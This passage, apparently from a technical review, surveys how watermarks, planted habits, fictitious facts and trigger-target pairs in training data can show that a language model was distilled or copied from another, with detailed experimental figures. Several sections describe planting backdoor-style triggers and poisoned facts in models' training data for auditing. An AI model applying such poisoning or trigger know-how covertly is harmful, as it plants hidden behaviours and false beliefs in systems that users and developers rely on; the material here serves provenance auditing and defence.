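|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁻⁴⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 2 tokens | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 4 tokens | 0.04 | 0.002 |

The marks in the training text itself were about equally easy to detect in all six cases, so the transfer itself weakened. These models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 possible one-token windows, about a billion two-token windows, and about 10¹⁸ four-token windows. The student trained on roughly 16 million tokens. Common one-token windows would have appeared thousands of times in that text, each time with the same green list, but most four-token windows would have appeared at most once. A longer window from the training text is also less likely to recur in the student's later answers.

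Longer windows make the mark harder to find in a student, but owners still have reason to prefer them, because short windows make the teacher's text more repetitive. Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) measured this for Gumbel-max marks in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*. With a window of two, 34 per cent of the three-token sequences in a typical text were repeats, against 9 per cent with a window of four and 3 per cent in unmarked text.

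### Teaching a model to write watermarked text

Gu and colleagues wanted the student to learn the watermark because a developer could then publicly release weights that produce marked text, without relying on users to run special sampling software. They used Llama 2 7B as both teacher and student, and trained the student on 640,000 marked samples of 256 tokens each, about ten times as much text as Sander and colleagues used. They then tested single 200-token passages for the mark.

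A larger window also made the mark harder to detect in the student's text. For a green-list mark with δ = 2, the median p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ when a single green list applied everywhere (a window of zero), 8 × 10⁻⁷ for a window of one and 0.1 for a window of two. For Gumbel-max marks, it was 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ for a window of two, 0.006 for three and 0.3 for four. The teacher's own text gave p-values below 10⁻⁷⁰ in all three Gumbel-max cases, so a mark that is very easy to detect in the teacher's text can be almost undetectable in a short passage from the student.

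A median p-value of 0.1 is not evidence on its own, but it is lower than the 0.5 an unmarked model would give. An auditor who pools hundreds of thousands of tokens can detect an effect that small, which explains how Sander and colleagues found a two-token mark so reliably. More training also makes the mark easier to detect. Gu and colleagues tried a second method, in which the student imitates the teacher's marked probabilities rather than its sampled text. Training five times as long with this method lowered the median for a window of two from 0.1 to 0.012.

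One of the watermarks they tested uses no window and instead takes its random numbers in order from a long secret list. Students learned this mark too, with a median p-value of 10⁻⁴, the lowest the test could give. A mark can therefore pass without repeated windows.

*MarkTune* (2025) distilled a student from a teacher that had a watermark trained into its weights. Both were versions of Llama 2 7B, and the student imitated the teacher's output probabilities. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector recognised 98 per cent of the teacher's texts and 92 per cent of the student's. The experiment did not cover smaller students. A developer rarely has access to all of a rival's output probabilities, so this was an easier test than distillation from text.

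If a teacher's weights already contain the output watermark, a copy of those weights will too, and an auditor could mistake the copy for a student trained on the teacher's answers. Gu and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on ordinary text removed the learned watermark, so an auditor may not make this mistake with a copy that has been fine-tuned further.

### Marking documents that already exist

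A model normally adds a watermark as it writes. To watermark an existing document, its owner can have a model rephrase it passage by passage and watermark the new wording. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* found that this works well on prose but poorly on computer code, where most changes of wording would break the program. In one setting for code, 71 per cent of programs still worked after a model with 8 billion weights rephrased them, and the detector caught only 29 per cent of those at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. With a 70-billion-weight model, 90 per cent still worked, but the detector caught none of them. Larger models put more of the probability on one next token, which leaves the watermark less room to change the choice.

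Rephrasing loses something even in prose. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge tells the ghost that there is "more of gravy than of grave" about him. The watermarked version has "more of gristle than of flesh", which roughly keeps the sense but loses the joke. A teacher's new answers have no original wording to lose, so this matters more to authors and publishers than to AI companies.

Watermarked documents can leave a trace even when they make up a tiny part of the training data. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) rephrased the questions of three standard tests with a green-list mark and added them to the training data of models with 1 billion weights, trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens. One of the tests, a set of school science questions called ARC-Easy, came to 112,000 tokens, so four exposures to it made up less than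 0.01% of the training data. Reading mode still gave a p-value of 10⁻³, and the model's score on the test rose by 4 percentage points. The p-value was about 3 × 10⁻⁶ with eight exposures, below 10⁻¹² with sixteen, and 0.5 with none, as expected.

Here the auditor had the exact text and open access to the model, and the model had been trained on the text several times. A longer window also helped, the reverse of the earlier result. After sixteen exposures, 53 per cent of the model's predictions were green whether the window was zero, one or two tokens. But an auditor may count each combination of window and predicted token only once, and longer windows produce more distinct combinations. Increasing the window from zero to two tokens raised the number of combinations from 5,000 to 47,000, so the p-value fell from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³⁹. A long window mainly hinders detection when the auditor has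 to guess which windows were in the student's training data.

In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), the owner rephrases each document several times, using a different key for each version, then publishes one version and keeps the rest private. The auditor compares how well the suspect model predicts the public and private versions of each document. If the model was trained on the published versions, it should predict them better than the private ones. Otherwise, there should be no consistent difference. Because the versions differ only in their keys, this provides the control that Qi and colleagues lacked when they compared news articles from different years. The method needs the model's token probabilities. It was tested on Pythia 1B, an open model given further training on deliberately contaminated data.

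In *Leave No TRACE*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on rephrased data could be detected from a model's text output alone. They marked whole datasets with SynthID-Text and fine-tuned three newer models of 3 to 7 billion weights on them. They then asked the models the datasets' own questions and scored only the 40,000 least predictable of every 100,000 tokens, where a watermark has most influence. On a set of medical questions, the p-value was 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² for Llama-3.2-3B and 6 × 10⁻⁸³ for Qwen2.5-7B, but only 0.05 for Phi-3-mini. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, the p-value for Phi-3-mini was 0.03. The two Phi-3-mini results are too weak to justify an accusation, although Zhang and colleagues describe the method as significant throughout.

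### Newer models and reasoning traces

Zhang and colleagues' work is a useful outside check, because Tom Sander and Pierre Fernandez also worked on the two main studies of 2026. Both studies were about reasoning traces, the long worked solutions that current models write before they answer. These traces are attractive training material for a competitor.

*TextSeal* tested this by training a student, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics solutions written by a teacher, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with a watermark window of three. The student was trained only on correct solutions, about 2,000 to 2,400 for each watermark. Gumbel-max, SynthID-Text and TextSeal marks all passed to the student. For TextSeal the p-value was 2 × 10⁻⁸⁴, or 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ when the detector gave more weight to positions where the wording was less predictable. The conditions were favourable, because all the training text was marked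 and the auditor had open access and ran reading mode on the same traces used in training.

*Watermark Basins* reports a much harder test. It used the same teacher with 24 kinds of student, from 135 million to 8.2 billion weights, and trained 1,200 students for each window length, each on 1,900 marked traces. The auditor had text-only access and no record of the traces, but knew that the subject was mathematics. Sander and colleagues' text-only test, using about a million tokens per student and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, detected 29 per cent of the students at a window length of one, 12 per cent at two and 1.3 per cent at three.

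The detection rate varied widely with the teacher. With a window of three, the same test caught 64 per cent of students trained on marked text from Llama-3.1-8B and 42 per cent of those trained on text from QwQ-32B, but only 2 per cent of those trained on text from gpt-oss-120B. Halving the sampling temperature, which makes the teacher choose its most likely tokens more often, also reduced the share caught with a window of one from 43 to 7 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

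*Watermark Basins* also introduces a text-only test that does not count green tokens. The auditor takes a small clean model, the probe, and calculates how its weights would have to change to make a given text more likely. This direction of change is called a gradient. The auditor averages the gradients over the suspect model's answers, then does the same for fresh teacher answers marked with the real key and for answers marked with each of 999 decoy keys that the owner has never used in public. Most of each gradient reflects the subject matter, so the auditor removes the 100 main directions in which clean models differ from one another. The score for a key k is the cosine similarity between what remains of the suspect's gradient and what remains of that key's gradient. If M is the number of decoys, the p-value is

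p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high as the real key) / (M + 1)

With 999 decoys, the p-value can't fall below 0.001. The auditor can measure directly from the decoys how a key should score when the student has had no contact with it. Because the test compares overall tendencies, the same windows don't have to reappear in the student's answers.

On the same students, the new test detected 79, 66 and 45 per cent with windows of one, two and three. Most of the students it missed had failed to learn the mathematics, which suggests that when a developer gains little from the teacher's traces, the student also picks up little of the watermark. However, the older test did better on students built on Gemma-2-2B with a window of one, detecting 88 per cent where the new test detected 7.

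The auditor also has to guess correctly which subject the student model was trained on. When the researchers used programming or chat prompts to test students trained on mathematics, the new test detected at most 5 per cent of them at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

Detection depended most on the share of traces that were marked. With a window of three and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the new test detected more than 90 per cent of students when at least three quarters of their traces were marked, but did no better than chance when the share was 10 per cent or less. The older test detected at most 2 per cent at any share. Sander and colleagues had reached a p-value near 10⁻⁵ with 10 per cent marked and the same kind of access, but they used a shorter window, a strong green-list bias and fine-tuning that could change all of the student's weights. The students in *Watermark Basins* learned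 from an undistorted watermark through a small set of added weights, a common way to fine-tune that takes less computing.

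## Can a mark be designed so that a student model inherits it?

Ordinary text watermarks are designed to identify a teacher's text. A student absorbs them only as a side effect of training, and the owner who sets the watermark's strength and window cannot tell how much of it will survive in a model that someone else trains. Researchers have since designed marks that students are meant to inherit. Some favour the tokens that should change the student most. Others plant a habit or a made-up fact that an auditor can check for by questioning the student.

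### Favouring the tokens that change a student most

A green-list watermark gives every green token the same bias, however implausible the token is at that point. Training on a token raises the student's score for it, but the same rise adds far more probability to a token that started at 30 per cent than to one that started at 0.1 per cent. Boosting implausible green tokens therefore makes the text worse and has little effect on the student.

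*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2026) builds a mark around this effect. It adapts antidistillation sampling, an earlier method that chooses the teacher's tokens to make any student trained on them worse. The adapted method has the milder aim of making the student more likely to pick green tokens later.

The owner can't know which model a competitor will train, so the method uses a proxy, a smaller model that stands in for the student. The ideal score for a candidate token t would be

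⟨∇ log q_t, ∇L⟩

Here q_t is the proxy's probability for t, L is the total probability the proxy gives to green tokens, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the proxy's weights. A training step on t moves the weights along the first gradient, and the product measures how much that step raises L. Computing this exactly would take a separate pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that training can move each token's score independently and equally easily, which is exactly true only if training changes nothing but the proxy's final layer. After they drop a term that is the same for every token, the score becomes

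Δ_t = q_t × (1[t ∈ S] − L)

S is the green list for the current window, and 1[t ∈ S] equals 1 if t is green and 0 if it is red. Green tokens therefore get positive scores and red tokens negative ones, and likely tokens get larger scores than unlikely ones of the same colour. The software multiplies Δ_t by a strength λ, adds the result to the teacher's own score for the token, and samples as usual.

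In this example, the text so far is "The soup was", and the teacher and the proxy agree on the probabilities of four possible next tokens. "Good" and "purple" are green, so L is 0.35. The last two columns compare the fingerprint at λ = 6 with an ordinary green-list bias of 1.9, which gives green tokens the same total probability.

| Next token | List | Original probability | Δ_t | With the fingerprint | With the ordinary bias |
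|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | Red | 50% | −0.175 | 13% | 17% |
| good | Green | 30% | +0.195 | 74% | 67% |
| cold | Red | 15% | −0.053 | 8% | 5% |
| purple | Green | 5% | +0.033 | 5% | 11% |

Both methods raise the green total from 35 to 78 per cent. The ordinary bias more than doubles the chance of purple soup, while the fingerprint leaves it almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues used much larger values of λ, from 64 to 384, in their examples of marked text. At those strengths the teacher would produce "good" almost every time, so the mark largely determines the teacher's wording wherever the proxy gives several tokens a reasonable probability.

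### How much the fingerprint proves

To test a student, the auditor gives it n pieces of text, no two of which end in the same window, and measures g, its average probability of continuing with a green token. With text-only access, g is the fraction of sampled next tokens that are green. If γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on each green list and g is above γ, then

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

This formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 differs from its expected value by a given amount or more. It gives an upper bound on the p-value, so any error favours the suspect. For 550 green tokens out of 1,000, it gives 0.007, whereas the exact coin-toss calculation gave 0.0009. A student with a green rate of 52 per cent would get a p-value of 0.45 from 1,000 positions and 0.0003 from 10,000.

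Xu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher and Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy. The student was either the same model as the proxy or Llama-3.2-3B, which comes from another developer. They used the Llama student to test what happens when the owner guesses the student's design wrongly. The teacher answered 7,473 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 8,192 prompts from OASST1, a collection of open-ended conversations. For 674 short programming tasks from MBPP, they used versions of the models suited to code. The window was two tokens and half the vocabulary was green.

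The auditor had the prompts used in training but not the answers. The teacher answered the same prompts again, and the auditor tested the student on the new answers. Many real audits would be harder, because the owner would have to guess which prompts the competitor had used.

For a given quality of teacher output, the fingerprint produced lower p-values than the green list on all three datasets. In the example that Xu and colleagues highlight, at equal teacher accuracy on the mathematics problems, the p-value falls from 0.09 with the green list to 0.01 with the fingerprint. That is an improvement, but 0.01 is still far from proof. As the earlier example of screening 1,000 models showed, a threshold of 0.01 can flag more clean models than models trained on the teacher's outputs. The result would be stronger evidence against one developer whom the owner already had good reason to suspect.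 More text would also help, because the number of positions, n, is in the exponent. Doubling n squares the p-value if the excess stays the same, so 0.01 would become 0.0001.

A second experiment gives more information about how often the test works. Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on fingerprinted mathematics answers, 100 on green-list answers and 100 on unmarked ones. The teacher's accuracy was 67 per cent with the fingerprint and 66 per cent with the green list. In the hardest case, where the student was unlike the proxy and they had access only to its text, they could detect 55 per cent of the fingerprinted students and 24 per cent of the green-list students without flagging any unmarked ones. With only 100 unmarked students, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

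The fingerprint also makes the teacher much less accurate. Its accuracy on the mathematics problems was about 80 per cent at λ = 64, 60 per cent at 172 and 40 per cent at 384. Few providers would sell such inaccurate answers to ordinary customers. Xu and colleagues expect a provider to switch the mark on only for requests that look like an attempt to copy the model, so the student would learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked text. In their tests of such mixtures, the evidence weakened as the marked share fell, and at small shares neither method worked well. The fingerprint's advantage over the green list also mostly disappeared when the auditor had the exact training answers and the student differed from the proxy.

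### Habits that an auditor can look for

An owner can use the teacher's behaviour as the mark. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher a system prompt (an instruction placed ahead of the user's message) telling it to end each answer with a question about the user's purpose or situation. The provider doesn't need to adjust the token probabilities, and the auditor only has to ask the suspect model ordinary questions and see how often it asks a question back.

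The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the 63 students, from three model families, trained on its answers to about 3,000 prompts. In one version, every answer was supposed to end with a question; in another, only about a fifth of the answers were supposed to. Another language model judged the students' answers to 561 new prompts, and its judgments agreed closely with those of human annotators. The table shows how often each model asked a follow-up question.

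| Model | Habit in every answer | Habit in about a fifth | No planted habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90.9% | 17.9% | 0.2% |
| Gemma student | 80.9% | 15.5% | 0.0% |
| OLMo student | 73.6% | 32.0% | 0.7% |
| Qwen student | 41.1% | 16.0% | 1.7% |

These effects are much larger than the few percentage points that a green-list test usually relies on. However, the strength of a habit doesn't reliably indicate how much marked text a student saw. The OLMo student asked questions almost twice as often as its teacher, and Yang and colleagues have no settled explanation for this.

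Every user can see a follow-up question, so Yang and colleagues also asked 20 people to chat with marked and unmarked versions of the teacher. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale differed by at most 0.2 points, but the study was too small to detect mild annoyance, and its formal test treated any difference of less than a full point as equivalent. The researchers also tried a less noticeable habit, adding a remark such as "In practice, this works best when ..." to about a fifth of the answers. Students from all three families picked it up, but used it in only 7 to 12 per cent of their answers.

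The main difficulty is deciding what score is normal for a clean model. As in the synonym test, there is no secret key from which to calculate that score, and many chatbots ask follow-up questions anyway. Yang and colleagues used students that had not yet been trained as chatbots, so the low figures in the last column probably understate how common such questions are among real suspects. An auditor would first need to measure how often many independent chatbots ask them.

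Habits that depend on the situation transfer less reliably than those that don't. *RedAct* (2026) planted both kinds of habit in records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools. Habits that did not depend on the situation, such as checking the computing environment, appeared in 93.6 to 100 per cent of the students' test runs, with false alarms in at most 1.9 per cent. Habits tied to a particular situation appeared in only 16 to 32 per cent, though with no false alarms. An agent shows such a habit only in the right situation, so the auditor has to create that situation or collect many more runs.

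Students also picked up habits in *Radioactive Feedback*, where the teacher supplied only scores out of 100. The teacher added five points to an adequate answer with a secretly preferred feature, such as one of two ways of solving a problem, and subtracted five for the alternative. When the researchers planted one preference at a time, the preferred feature became 6 to 65 percentage points more common in the students' answers, while accuracy changed by between −0.3 and +2.1 points.

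The full mark combined four such preferences. Four two-way choices have only 16 combinations, so a clean model could easily match the secret combination by luck. The researchers therefore compared each suspect with 100 reference models that had not received the marked scores. All eight marked students scored higher than every reference model, which gave each a p-value of about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 references. None of 40 models from other families crossed the threshold.

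### Signatures tied to neurons

Another design ties the mark to the activity of neurons inside the teacher. The owner picks neurons that are active fairly often and assigns each a secret pattern that raises the probabilities of some tokens and lowers those of others. The owner then trains the teacher further to build these patterns into its weights, with a penalty for straying too far from its original behaviour. To test a suspect, the auditor finds passages that activate one of the chosen neurons in the teacher and checks whether the suspect's token probabilities on those passages shift in that neuron's secret pattern. The auditor repeats the calculation with 1,000 random patterns to see what to expect by chance.

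The suspect model doesn't need a matching neuron, because the teacher's neurons are used only to sort the passages. A small 2026 trial used a 7-billion-weight teacher and a 1.5-billion-weight student from the same family. It clearly detected the signature when the student had imitated the teacher's full output probabilities. When the student had learned from text alone, the p-value was 0.012, or 0.035 after correcting for the unmarked teacher's own tendencies, and neither met the trial's threshold. The design therefore remains unproven for distillation from text, the usual case. It also requires access to the suspect's token probabilities.

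### Facts and triggers planted in training data

Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer trained on their documents, and some of their methods could in principle also help the owner of a teacher model. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) invented a dish called Heritage Pie, supposedly from Argentina and made with pheasant, okra and papaya. They had a language model write many passages about it, varied enough that a developer's duplicate filters would have difficulty recognising them.

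In small models trained from scratch on 100 million tokens, 256 such passages left a detectable trace, although they made up less than 0.1 per cent of the data. The trace was weaker when the same number of passages was mixed into a billion tokens. Cui and colleagues detected the trace by comparing how well a model predicted the planted facts with how well it predicted 1,000 alternatives, such as a Heritage Pie from France.

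Cui and colleagues then gave two larger models, OLMo-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, further training on 100 million tokens with 1,000 longer passages mixed in, followed by fine-tuning on quiz questions. Asked about the pie, the models gave the planted answers 77 and 69 per cent of the time. This test works with text-only access. They report that these scores lie about 15 standard deviations above those for randomly chosen answers, which would be overwhelming evidence if the scores followed a bell curve. But the evidence can't be stronger than the odds against guessing the secret combination. If each of the four attributes had 20 equally plausible values, those odds would be 160,000 to one. That would still be very strong evidence, but asking the same question another hundred times would not strengthen it.

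A publisher can hide such passages from human visitors to its website, but a teacher model's owner would have to put them in answers that customers read. The owner would then be knowingly telling customers false things, which seems worse than slightly odd wording, even when the subject is trivial.

In *Unshaken by Weak Embedding*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues designed a mark for people who sell data to a broker and suspect that the broker resells it without paying them. The seller adds a secret trigger, such as a rare word, to the inputs of 1 per cent of the examples and replaces each of their outputs with one of two targets, in a fixed ratio such as 2 to 8. A model trained on the data should then produce the targets in about that ratio whenever the trigger appears. An auditor can check for both the targets and the ratio.

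The average success rate was 89.4 per cent over several image and text datasets. This is roughly the share of triggered inputs that brought out the planted response, not the share of offending models caught. The text-generation tests used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In those tests, the test for the targets alone failed every time, with p-values of 0.6 or more, while the test of the ratio gave p-values between about 0.01 and 0.0001. Wang and colleagues take the smaller of the two p-values and accept anything below 0.05. Because either test can produce a pass, the risk of falsely accusing a clean model could be almost 10 per cent. Halving the threshold would fix this, and the text-generation results would still pass.

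This design does not carry over directly to distillation, because the trigger is in the input. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* notes that a teacher's owner controls the teacher's answers but not the questions or the rest of the training data, so it puts both the trigger and the target in the answer. An assistant model rewrites the teacher's reasoning to include a secret pairing of the form "trigger = target", and the auditor later gives the student the trigger and checks for the target. The study reports reliable detection from a few queries with essentially no false alarms.

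### Choosing between the designs

The experiments used different models, tasks and thresholds, so the designs can't be ranked by their detection figures. The table compares what each design requires and what its tests have shown.

| Design | Cost to the text | Access needed | Basis for the p-value | Evidence of inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprint | Lower teacher accuracy | Text-only or open | Random key | 55% of students detected in the hardest case |
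| Follow-up questions | Visible habit, little effect on 20 users' ratings | Text-only | None from a key; needs comparison models | Strong in three student families |
| Preferences in scores | No teacher text; small changes in student accuracy | Text-only | Rank among 100 reference models | All eight marked students detected |
| Neuron signatures | Limited by a penalty during training | Open | Comparison with random patterns | Weak when the student learned from text |
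| Fictitious facts | False statements | Text-only after fine-tuning | Random choice of facts | Strong in two larger models, but not tested by distillation |
| Triggers with a fixed ratio | Altered examples, 1% of the data | Text-only | Two tests with too lenient a threshold | Shown on GPT-2, but not tested by distillation |

A mark that a student can learn is also easier for the student's developer to notice. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) shows this trade-off in models that control robots. One of its marks was hidden in the random numbers behind each action and left no persistent pattern. When the test compared a student trained on the marked actions with an unmarked student, it ranked the first higher about 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. A cruder mark, which pushed the robot's actions in the same direction whenever the robot was in a given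 state, raised this to between 74 and 87 per cent.

Improving the test instead of the mark avoids this problem because it leaves the teacher's text unchanged. *Watermark Basins* does this with a gradient test for ordinary watermarks, but neither that study nor Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. The outcome also depends partly on how the developer trains the student, which the owner does not control. With a window of three and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the gradient test caught 16 per cent of students when the developer fine-tuned a small set of added weights, and every student when that set was 32 times as large.

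Planted habits leave the largest traces, but keyed marks give more trustworthy p-values. An owner might get some of both advantages by using the key to draw several habits at random from a long list of equally natural alternatives, much as Cui and colleagues drew the ingredients of their pie. The auditor could then compare the chosen combination with all the others, without needing to know how common each habit is among chatbots.

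## Can marks in weights show that one model was built from another?

A weight mark is copied whenever a model's weights are copied, whereas the marks described so far are passed on through a teacher's text. An auditor who has the suspect model's weights can calculate the mark directly from them. If the model is available only through a company's website, the auditor has to send it questions and look for the mark in the replies.

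The simplest mark an owner can check by prompting a model is a secret response to a nonsensical prompt, added by fine-tuning. An unrelated model would almost never give that response. But nothing else in the model depends on it, so further training can erase it, and a company that notices the strange prompt can block it. Recent designs spread the mark over many weights or tie it to something the model needs.

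### A sum over secret weights

In *LineageMark* (2026), Zhang, Xu and Zhu designed a mark for models that pass through several hands, where each developer adds a mark without damaging the earlier ones. A mark is a string of 32 bits. For each bit, the developer's key picks a scattered group of weights W and gives each one a coefficient φ of +1 or −1. The bit is the sign of the sum

z = Σ φᵢWᵢ

In an unmarked model, z is about as likely to be positive as negative. To write a 1, the software raises z to at least 0.5, and to write a 0, it lowers z to −0.5 or less. If z starts at −0.1 and the bit should be 1, the software must raise z by at least 0.6, which it can do by changing 600 weights by 0.001 each. Later fine-tuning also changes these weights, but those changes are unrelated to the secret coefficients, so their effects on the sum largely cancel out.

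The software edits only weights that matter to the model's behaviour and that compression should disturb little. It also repeats each bit of the mark in several weight matrices. To read a bit, the auditor adds up the results from those matrices, counting larger sums more heavily. The auditor needs the key and the suspect model's weights, but not the original model.

The tests used three of Meta's older open models, from the OPT series, with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights. The original developer added a mark, and three later contributors each fine-tuned all the weights on medical, legal or mathematical data before adding their own. Every mark could be read without error at every stage. When an earlier method called EmMark was tested the same way, only 44 per cent of the bits in its mark were correct after the first round of medical fine-tuning, which is no better than guessing.

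In the largest model, all four marks survived compression to 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, more than 90 per cent of each mark was still correct. Setting a random 60 per cent of the weights to zero reduced accuracy to 84 per cent for the worst mark. Fine-tuning with steps 2,000 times as large as in the main tests reduced accuracy to 78 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues accept a claim if at least 24 of the 32 bits match. If each bit had an even chance of matching, a wrong key would pass about 0.35 per cent of the time, and one of the 200 trials with wrong keys did pass. That is too lenient for a serious accusation. Requiring 29 matches would reduce the chance to about one in 800,000, and every mark in the 4-bit test would still have passed. At the 24-bit threshold, an earlier method, ELLMark, accepted 176 of 200 wrong keys, so an auditor should try wrong keys before trusting a match. LineageMark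 also does not recover the order in which contributors added their marks.

### A mark hidden in known facts

A mark should be harder to erase if it is part of something the model has to keep. *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) hides each bit of the mark in a fact that the model already gets right, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The model represents "Paris" internally as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. For each fact, the owner generates two random directions at right angles to each other, one for 0 and one for 1. The owner then edits the weights so that the internal representation of "Paris" points towards the one for the secret bit, while the model still answers "France".

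An auditor with the weights can run the model on "Paris" and check which direction is closer. An auditor without the weights needs the model's scores for a small set of tokens that respond strongly to the mark. Later training shifts those scores, so the auditor uses other facts, which carry no bits, to estimate the shift and correct for it. In a test on five models, the correction reduced the share of misread bits from 5–16 per cent to at most 1.6 per cent, or one bit in 64.

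Dai and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The mark remained almost fully readable after fine-tuning and 8-bit compression, with either kind of access. Merging caused the most errors, with up to 4.1 per cent of bits wrong. In the same tests, older secret-response marks did little better than chance at separating descendants from unrelated models. The 64-bit mark changed scores on 15 standard tasks by about two percentage points on average.

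Two of the results show less than they seem to. The merged model combined the marked model (70 per cent) with a fine-tuned copy of it (30 per cent), so both parents carried the mark. In the distillation test, the researchers put the mark in the student and then trained the student on another model's knowledge. That test shows that the mark survives more training, but not that a student can pick it up from a teacher's text.

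For ownership claims, Dai and colleagues recommend requiring an exact match of all 64 bits, which an unrelated model would produce by chance only once in 2⁶⁴ attempts. This rule is stricter than necessary. Even with the correction, the reading without weights had one wrong bit for three of the five models, so their owner could not have claimed them. Allowing up to four wrong bits would have let the owner claim all three, with the chance of a false match still about one in 27 trillion.

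### A watermark in one subject

Some companies provide only text, without token scores. One option is to train an ordinary text watermark into the weights, but Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed such a watermark. In *Robust LLM Fingerprinting via Domain-Specific Watermarks* (2025), Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues tried to make the watermark last longer by confining it to one kind of text, such as text about health, text about mathematics or text in French.

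On French text, for example, the model learned to imitate its original probabilities with a green-list bias that multiplies the odds of green tokens by about 55. On other text, the training penalised it for giving any token more probability than the original model did. To test a suspect model, the auditor asks ordinary questions in French and counts green tokens in the replies. Before any further fine-tuning, ten replies were enough to meet a p-value threshold of 10⁻⁵ in most cases, and 200 were enough in all of them.

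The researchers marked a small Llama model and a Qwen model, then fine-tuned them further. The table shows how accurately the test identified them from 1,000 replies. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Marked subject | Llama, general fine-tuning | Qwen, general fine-tuning | Llama, same subject | Qwen, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Mathematics | 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
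| French | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After fine-tuning on the marked subject, 1,000 replies restore near-perfect accuracy for only three of the six models, although Gloaguen and colleagues state the result without this limit. Mathematics is a poor subject to mark because it leaves little freedom in the wording. The mark in French lasted best, but it lowered GPT-4's ratings of the Llama model's French answers from 6 to 3.3 out of 10.

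A student could learn this mark from the model's French answers, particularly because the mark's window is only one token long, so finding it would not distinguish a copy from a student.

### Do the weights need a mark at all?

Copied weights have a recognisable origin even if the owner planted no mark in them. Training starts from random numbers, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a consequence of this that does not depend on the training data. Each layer of a model contains thousands of hidden units, each of which computes one number. Shuffling the units does not change the model's output, as long as their connections move with them. The random start therefore determines which unit computes what, and unit 17 in one model has no particular connection with unit 17 in a model trained from a separate start. Fine-tuning normally leaves the units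 in the same positions.

The test compares two models of the same design:

1. It measures the cosine similarity between the weights of every unit in a layer of one model and every unit in the same layer of the other.
2. It finds the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity.
3. It calculates how strongly the positions of the paired units correlate.
4. It converts the correlation into a p-value and combines the p-values of all the layers.

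If the models are independent, the best pairing is a random shuffle, so the p-value is exact. The possible shuffles provide the comparison, so the test, unlike Thakur and Khoury's score, doesn't need independently trained models for calibration.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of the Llama 7B design. The p-values were effectively zero for all 69 related pairs. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens. For Llama 2 and four unrelated models, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.88. Two models trained on the same data from different random starts also showed no sign of a relationship, so a shared training set should not lead to a false accusation. The test confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2 70B.

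Someone who has copied a model can defeat this version by shuffling the units. A second version pairs the units twice, using a different set of numbers that pass through the layer each time, and checks that the pairings agree. A shuffle changes both pairings in the same way, so it doesn't affect whether they agree. This version does not give an exact p-value, but its results were spread much as p-values should be on 141 pairs of unrelated models, and were almost zero on pairs of related models.

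Both versions need the weights of both models, and neither shows whether one model descends from the other or both descend from a third. They also classify a distilled student as independent if its training started from its own random weights, however much of the teacher's text it learned from.

### Evidence from the order of training

When the suspect model's weights are secret, an auditor might compare the two models' outputs. *Provable Model Provenance Set* used this approach, but it can mislead because unrelated models trained on similar data can behave alike. Zhu and colleagues found that, by one measure, Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of the unrelated first Llama model than to those of its own descendant, CodeLlama.

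*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using the order of the training data. A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped clean and written over, leaving traces of the earlier writing. Similarly, a language model remembers text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Developers usually shuffle their training data, so the order is random, and a model that another developer built independently should not reflect it.

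The owner takes a random sample of n training passages, measures the probability that the suspect model gives each one, and calculates the rank correlation ρ between these probabilities and the passages' positions in training. For an unrelated model, the quantity

t = ρ√((n − 2)/(1 − ρ²))

follows a known distribution, which gives the p-value. The correlations are tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the sample has to be large. A correlation of 0.01 gives a p-value of about 0.16 with 10,000 passages and about 10⁻²³ with a million. Some passages are easier to predict than others, and dividing by the probabilities from an unrelated reference model removes much of this variation. It reduced the number of queries about tenfold.

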